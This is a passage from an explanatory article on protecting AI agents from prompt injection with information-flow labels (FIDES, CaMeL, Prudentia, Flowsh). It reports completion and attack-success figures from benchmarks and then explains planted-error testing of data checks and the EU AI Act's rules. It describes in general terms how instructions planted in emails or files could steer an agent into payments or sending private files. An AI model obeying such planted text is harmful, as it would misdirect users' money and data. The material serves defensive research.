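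Information-flow control labels data by origin and restricts how data with each label can be used, so it doesn't have to judge whether the email is honest. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Before each consequential action, such as a payment, a program checks the labels and blocks the action if untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. Separate labels record who may read the data, so the agent can't send private files to a stranger.

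Suppose a user asks an agent to find a meeting request in recent emails and add the meeting to a calendar. A plain agent would lose most of its abilities after reading one email, because every later decision would count as untrusted. Microsoft's FIDES system reduces this problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work.

1. The agent fetches the emails. FIDES stores their text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
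2. The planning model asks a second language model, which cannot use tools, whether the text contains a meeting request. The second model can reply only "yes" or "no".
3. If the reply is "yes", the second model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
4. The planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool without having read the emails.

A malicious email could still produce a false "no" or a wrong date, but it could not give the planning model new instructions, because a yes-or-no reply cannot contain them. Costa and colleagues did not test this restricted reply because most of the test tasks did not need it.

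CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is stricter. Its planning model writes a whole program from the user's request before it sees any tool's output. The system then checks each tool call against the origin and context of the data, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas a FIDES agent may choose to read a hidden variable and accept tighter limits from then on.

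### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, with planted instructions for testing attacks. The table shows the share of these tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Plain agent with label checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
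| FIDES with label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against the plain agent and never against either agent with label checks. Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as to schedule a payment, and the label checks are meant to block that. Other failures came from GPT-4o's poor handling of variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent.

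CaMeL did worse in a later test, reported in *SecureClaw* (2026). It stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. The researchers ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have put it at a disadvantage. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL needs a full description of each tool's output in advance, because its program must process output that the planning model has not seen. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions lack this information.

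More precise rules can recover some of the loss. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies on a GPT-4o agent. In every row below, the agent also used a simple defence built into AgentDojo, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. Without that defence or a policy, the agent completed 79.0 percent of the ordinary tasks, and 25.2 percent of attacks succeeded.

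| Policy | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None (repeated request only) | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| FIDES's label policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Rules for each action and its details | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The more precise rules check whether the user asked for the action and whether details such as the recipient come from an acceptable source. With these rules, an agent can still send a message the user requested after reading an untrusted web page. The 33.2 percent figure comes from an agent that did not hide untrusted text as FIDES does, so it does not measure FIDES as a whole.

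Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to label checks because they compare a protected agent that works alone with an unprotected one that would need constant supervision to be safe. If a person has to approve every consequential action, the fair comparison is how much each agent can do without approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, a plain agent completed 24 percent of AgentDojo tasks without approval, and FIDES completed 50 percent. Prudentia, a version of FIDES that takes the rules into account when planning, completed 59 percent.

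Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But any malicious instruction the user overlooks in the email also becomes trusted.

The newest results come from Flowsh, which applies labels to an agent's command line. Kim and colleagues had GPT-6.2 Sol attempt 17 office tasks three times each, and compared Flowsh with sandboxes, which restrict a program to fixed lists of files and websites. For attacks, they assumed the worst case, where the attacker controls everything the model writes after it reads the planted text.

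| Protection | Completed with a person approving | Approval requests per completed task | Completed with nobody approving | Attacks that succeeded with nobody approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

With a person available to approve requests, Flowsh lowered the task completion rate by about 8 percentage points and cut the number of requests by more than four fifths. Without a person, it lowered the completion rate by 35 points. All of that loss came from tasks that combined untrusted data with private data, where Flowsh completed 6 of 27 runs. It completed all 24 runs of the other tasks. The figures with approval assume a person who refuses every attack and approves everything else.

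Labels also tend to spread, because one untrusted item makes everything derived from it untrusted. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this "label creep" in teams of agents, using labels for sensitive data, which spread in the same way. Direct links between agents reduced the spread, because messages no longer passed through other agents, which would have become restricted too. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. But no arrangement stopped the spread completely, so systems need a safe way to remove labels, such as the endorsement in Prudentia.

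This protection can fail when the labels are wrong. In its tests, Flowsh treated software repositories as trusted, so a malicious program published in one would have carried a trusted label. Labels also don't show whether data is true, so label checks would let an agent act on readings from a stuck thermometer that its owner trusts. Kolluri and colleagues note that these checks cannot prevent a model's own errors either, such as misreading a request.

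An agent that pays bills needs both kinds of protection. If an email from a supplier gives a new bank account, the label check stops the agent from paying into it automatically. The user may then endorse the email, but the endorsement doesn't make the account number more likely to be right. If paying the wrong account would cost 1,000 and phoning the supplier costs 20, calling is still worthwhile whenever the chance that the account number is wrong exceeds 2 percent.

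## Test the checks by planting known errors

In live use, nobody knows which inputs are wrong, so nobody can count the errors a check misses. A reviewer can instead plant known errors in copies of real data and watch what the system does with them. Engineers have long used this method, called fault injection, to test computer systems.

Suppose a company has an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. A reviewer could test it in five steps.

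1. List the errors that could do harm, such as an amount in the wrong currency, an old bank account or an invoice entered twice.
2. Plant one error in each of many copies of real invoices, and record where it is and what the correct value was.
3. Keep a version of each invoice without the planted error, as a matched clean case.
4. Run the whole system on both versions, with a simulated bank. Testing a check by itself would not show whether the agent acts on the alarm.
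5. For every run, record whether the system noticed a problem, whether the error changed its answer, whether it warned the user and whether it completed the task.

The catalogue by Bhadauria and colleagues can help with the first step. It sorts 35 types of error into missing, incorrect and redundant data. Some of these have rarely been studied, such as disguised missing values ("Unknown" or −99 in place of a gap) and swapped words ("CA 91 Street" for "91 CA Street"). The catalogue covers only database tables, so the reviewer has to add faults in documents and tools.

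A program should confirm that each planted error reaches the system. In Kraishan's experiment, two kinds of fault affected a particular tool and took effect in only 71 and 74 percent of their runs, because the agent did not always call that tool. Kraishan excluded the other runs, since an agent cannot notice a fault it never encounters. A self-test beforehand had confirmed that faults occurred exactly once, that wrong values had the same type as the real ones, and that clean runs contained no planted fault.

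### Make the planted errors resemble real ones

Researchers often plant errors at random. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025), for example, added typing errors, missing values, swapped cells and random noise to 10, 20 or 30 percent of the cells in ten clean datasets. Errors this dense also damage the neighbouring values a check might use for comparison. If each cell has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, a row of ten cells has a 65 percent chance of containing at least one error.

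Real errors often follow a pattern. calgo-lab's *tab_err*, an open-source Python library, lets users choose the type of error, how many values it affects, and how those values are selected. In *CURED*, a demonstration tool built on the library, Chandler, Jäger and colleagues (2026) describe three mechanisms for selecting the values.

| Mechanism | What the location of an error depends on | Example in the invoices |
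|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | Nothing in the data | A clerk occasionally hits the wrong key. |
| At random | Another column | One supplier's amounts are in cents instead of euros. |
| Not at random | The value itself | Amounts of 10,000 or more lose their first digit because the field is too short. |

The measured recall can depend heavily on which records the planted errors affect. Suppose a rule rejects any amount above 100,000, and the planted error multiplies amounts by 100. The rule catches the error only if the correct amount was above 1,000. If a tenth of all invoices are that large, planting errors at random gives a recall of 10 percent. But suppose the real fault affects only one supplier. The true recall is 100 percent if that supplier's invoices are always above 1,000, and it may be zero if the supplier sells stationery.

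Cleaning can also help by different amounts even when recall is the same. Chandler and colleagues report that one cleaning method found about 65 percent of planted errors under all three mechanisms and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of the sound cells. But cleaning improved a model's later predictions about five times as much when the errors depended on another column as when they were completely random.

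A reviewer who has a log of past errors can use MechDetect, the method by Jung and colleagues described earlier, to choose a mechanism. If MechDetect finds that the errors depend on the data, it predicts their locations again without the column that contains them. A less accurate prediction suggests that the errors depend on that column's own values. In tests on 101 datasets with planted missing values, MechDetect identified the right mechanism 89 percent of the time. Chandler and colleagues found that, for other types of error, it correctly identified dependence on the column's own values only 71 to 73 percent of the time.

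Language models can also generate errors. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) fine-tunes them on 12 real datasets from ten fields, so that the generated errors have the same types and patterns as the real ones. This could help a company that has no records of its own errors. Where such records exist, they are probably the better starting point, because the company's errors may differ from those in public datasets.

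### Clean cases

A system that flags everything catches every planted error, so the test also needs clean cases to measure false alarms. Some should be unusual but correct, such as a genuine invoice for ten times the normal amount or a supplier who really has changed banks. The clean version should also pass through the same editing program as the altered one. Otherwise, if planting an error also changes the date format, the system might react to the format instead of the error.

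Real data already contains some errors, so a person should examine every clean case that the system flags. In about a fifth of Kraishan's 384 clean runs, the tool itself returned a real error, such as a failed login, at the point under study. Agents correctly acknowledged 90 percent of these errors, and Kraishan left them out of the false alarm rate.

Running each clean case at least twice shows how much the results vary by chance. Kraishan compared the final state of each simulated environment, such as its files and bookings, with the state the same model had reached without a fault. Two clean runs of the same task reached the same state only 63 percent of the time. Runs with a quiet fault matched a clean run 60 percent of the time, so most of the mismatches would have occurred anyway. Removing a tool was the only fault that clearly made a difference, lowering the match rate to 40 percent.

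### Record four results separately

A single success score would combine problems that need different fixes. In this table, "answer changed" means the planted error made the answer differ from the clean-case answer.

| Noticed | Answer changed | User warned | Task completed | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Improve the check, because the error passed unseen. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Find out why the system did not act on its doubt. |
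| Yes | No | Yes | No | Look for a better fallback, because the system stopped safely but did not do its job. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Nothing, because this is the desired result. |
| No | No | No | Yes | Find out whether the system used the input at all. |

The answer and the task need separate entries because a wrong value can affect one without the other. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and reports it to the user, its files and bookings may still be correct. Kraishan gives this as a reason quiet faults barely changed the final state, even though agents often missed them.

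Quiet faults should be scored separately from loud ones. Three of Kraishan's four kinds of fault were loud, and agents noticed the fault in 82 percent of all runs that had one. The rate for quiet faults alone was much lower, and adding more loud faults to the test would raise the average without any improvement in the agents.

Pooling results from different kinds of faults can also hide whether noticing a fault helps an agent recover. In Kraishan's experiment, agents reached the expected state in 55.6 percent of runs when they noticed the fault and 55.7 percent when they did not. But they noticed a missing tool far more often than a wrong value, and a missing tool was harder to recover from. Among faults of the same kind, agents that noticed the fault were more likely to recover. Part of this difference came from differences between the models that noticed faults more often and those that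 noticed them less, so the experiment does not establish how much noticing itself helps.

### Check the grader

A program can compare answers and final states, but judging whether an agent noticed a problem or gave a clear warning requires reading what it wrote. A language model can do this for thousands of runs if people first check its grades on a sample. The grader should not know which runs contain planted errors.

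Simple agreement can look better than it is, because two graders will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In 85.9 percent of 92 runs, Kraishan's model and a human grader agreed on whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The published kappa of 0.69 implies a chance agreement of about 55 percent, since (0.859 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.69. An earlier scheme had a third category for agents that noticed an oddity and explained it away. Kappa was only 0.47 under that scheme, so Kraishan drew no conclusions from the third category.

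Grading errors distort a measured rate most when the outcome is rare. Suppose agents warn the user in 4 percent of runs, and the grader mislabels 10 percent of the runs with a warning and 10 percent of those without. It will report warnings in 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1, or about 13 percent of runs, more than three times the true rate. A person should therefore read every run the grader marks as containing a warning.

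### How many errors to plant

If a check misses a share m of errors, and each error is an independent trial, the chance that it catches all n planted errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that a perfect result still allows at 95 percent confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Errors planted, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
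| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With 100 planted errors, one miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate to 4.7 percent, and three misses raise it to 7.6 percent. The calculation applies to each kind of error separately. If the 100 errors consist of ten each of ten kinds, the miss rate for any one kind could still be as high as 26 percent even if the checks catch every error.

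The same formula applies to false alarms, but 100 cases are usually too few to measure them. If the system flags none of 100 clean cases, its false alarm rate could still be 3 percent. If 1 percent of 10,000 inputs are wrong, that rate would produce 297 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. Clean cases are easier to prepare because nobody has to plant errors in them, so a test can include thousands.

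Repeating similar cases adds less information than testing new ones. Kraishan measured how often agents noticed quiet faults in 374 runs of only 24 tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval, adjusted for the repeated tasks, was 46 to 71 percent, about what 57 independent runs would give. If all 374 runs had been independent, it would have been about 54 to 64 percent. A reviewer with a limited budget should therefore add more varied cases before repeating runs.

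### Errors that nobody planted

These limits hold only for errors like the ones in the test. Suppose a check catches all 3,000 planted errors but misses every error of a kind that nobody thought to plant. If that kind makes up 5 percent of the errors in live use, the check misses at least 5 percent of live errors, and planting another 3,000 errors of the original kinds would not reveal this. The reviewer can reduce this risk by asking people who did not build the check to choose some of the planted errors, and by adding each new kind of error found in live use to the test.

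An attacker who adapts is harder to test for, because a planted error stays the same however the check responds. If a check stops 99 percent of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each rejection will usually need fewer attempts. The reviewer can ask a skilled person to attack the system and record how many attempts they need to succeed, but a better attacker may still succeed sooner.

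Abdelmaksoud, Rieck and Abedjan (2025), in *Towards Identifying Intent of Data Errors*, point out that existing machine-learning pipelines generally do not distinguish accidental errors from deliberate ones. They propose research on estimating the likelihood that an error was deliberate. Until such methods exist, a test report should give separate results for accidental and deliberate errors.

### What the EU AI Act requires

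The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to deal with errors in data but does not prescribe a planted-error test. An amendment signed on 8 July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. For most systems already on the market by those dates, the requirements apply only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

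The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the current rules for the data that developers use to train, validate and test a system. The datasets must be relevant to the system's purpose, representative enough for it and, as far as possible, free of errors and gaps. Developers must also manage matters such as the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, and work out how to deal with any shortcomings.

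Planted errors can help a developer estimate how many real ones remain in a dataset. If a screen catches 80 percent of the planted wrong labels and also finds 400 real ones, the dataset probably had about 500 real errors, so about 100 remain. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. In the ImageNet audit described earlier, reviewers confirmed 2,916 of the flagged errors. If the screen had caught 90 percent of randomly planted wrong labels, the estimated total would have been 3,240 errors, but the experts' review of unflagged images implied about 10,000.

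According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a system in use must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within it or in its environment. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, they must also guard against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

Two other provisions determine how a planted-error test could serve as evidence. The European Commission's *Article 9* page requires testing before a system goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the developer has set in advance. The Commission's *Annex IV* page requires the technical documentation to include the test procedures, the measures of robustness, and logs and reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.

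Before the test, the company with the invoice agent could require 95 percent confidence that at most 5 percent of each listed kind of quiet fault would change a payment without a warning. It would meet this threshold if it planted 59 independent errors of each kind and had no failures, or planted 93 and had one. The signed report would also need to include the list of errors, the false alarm rate and the version of the system, since a later version could behave differently.

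The Act does not specify an acceptable miss rate. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15. Official technical standards, called harmonised standards, should eventually help, because the Act presumes that a system conforming to them meets the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one, on quality management, has appeared so far. For now, developers have to justify their own choice of errors and thresholds.
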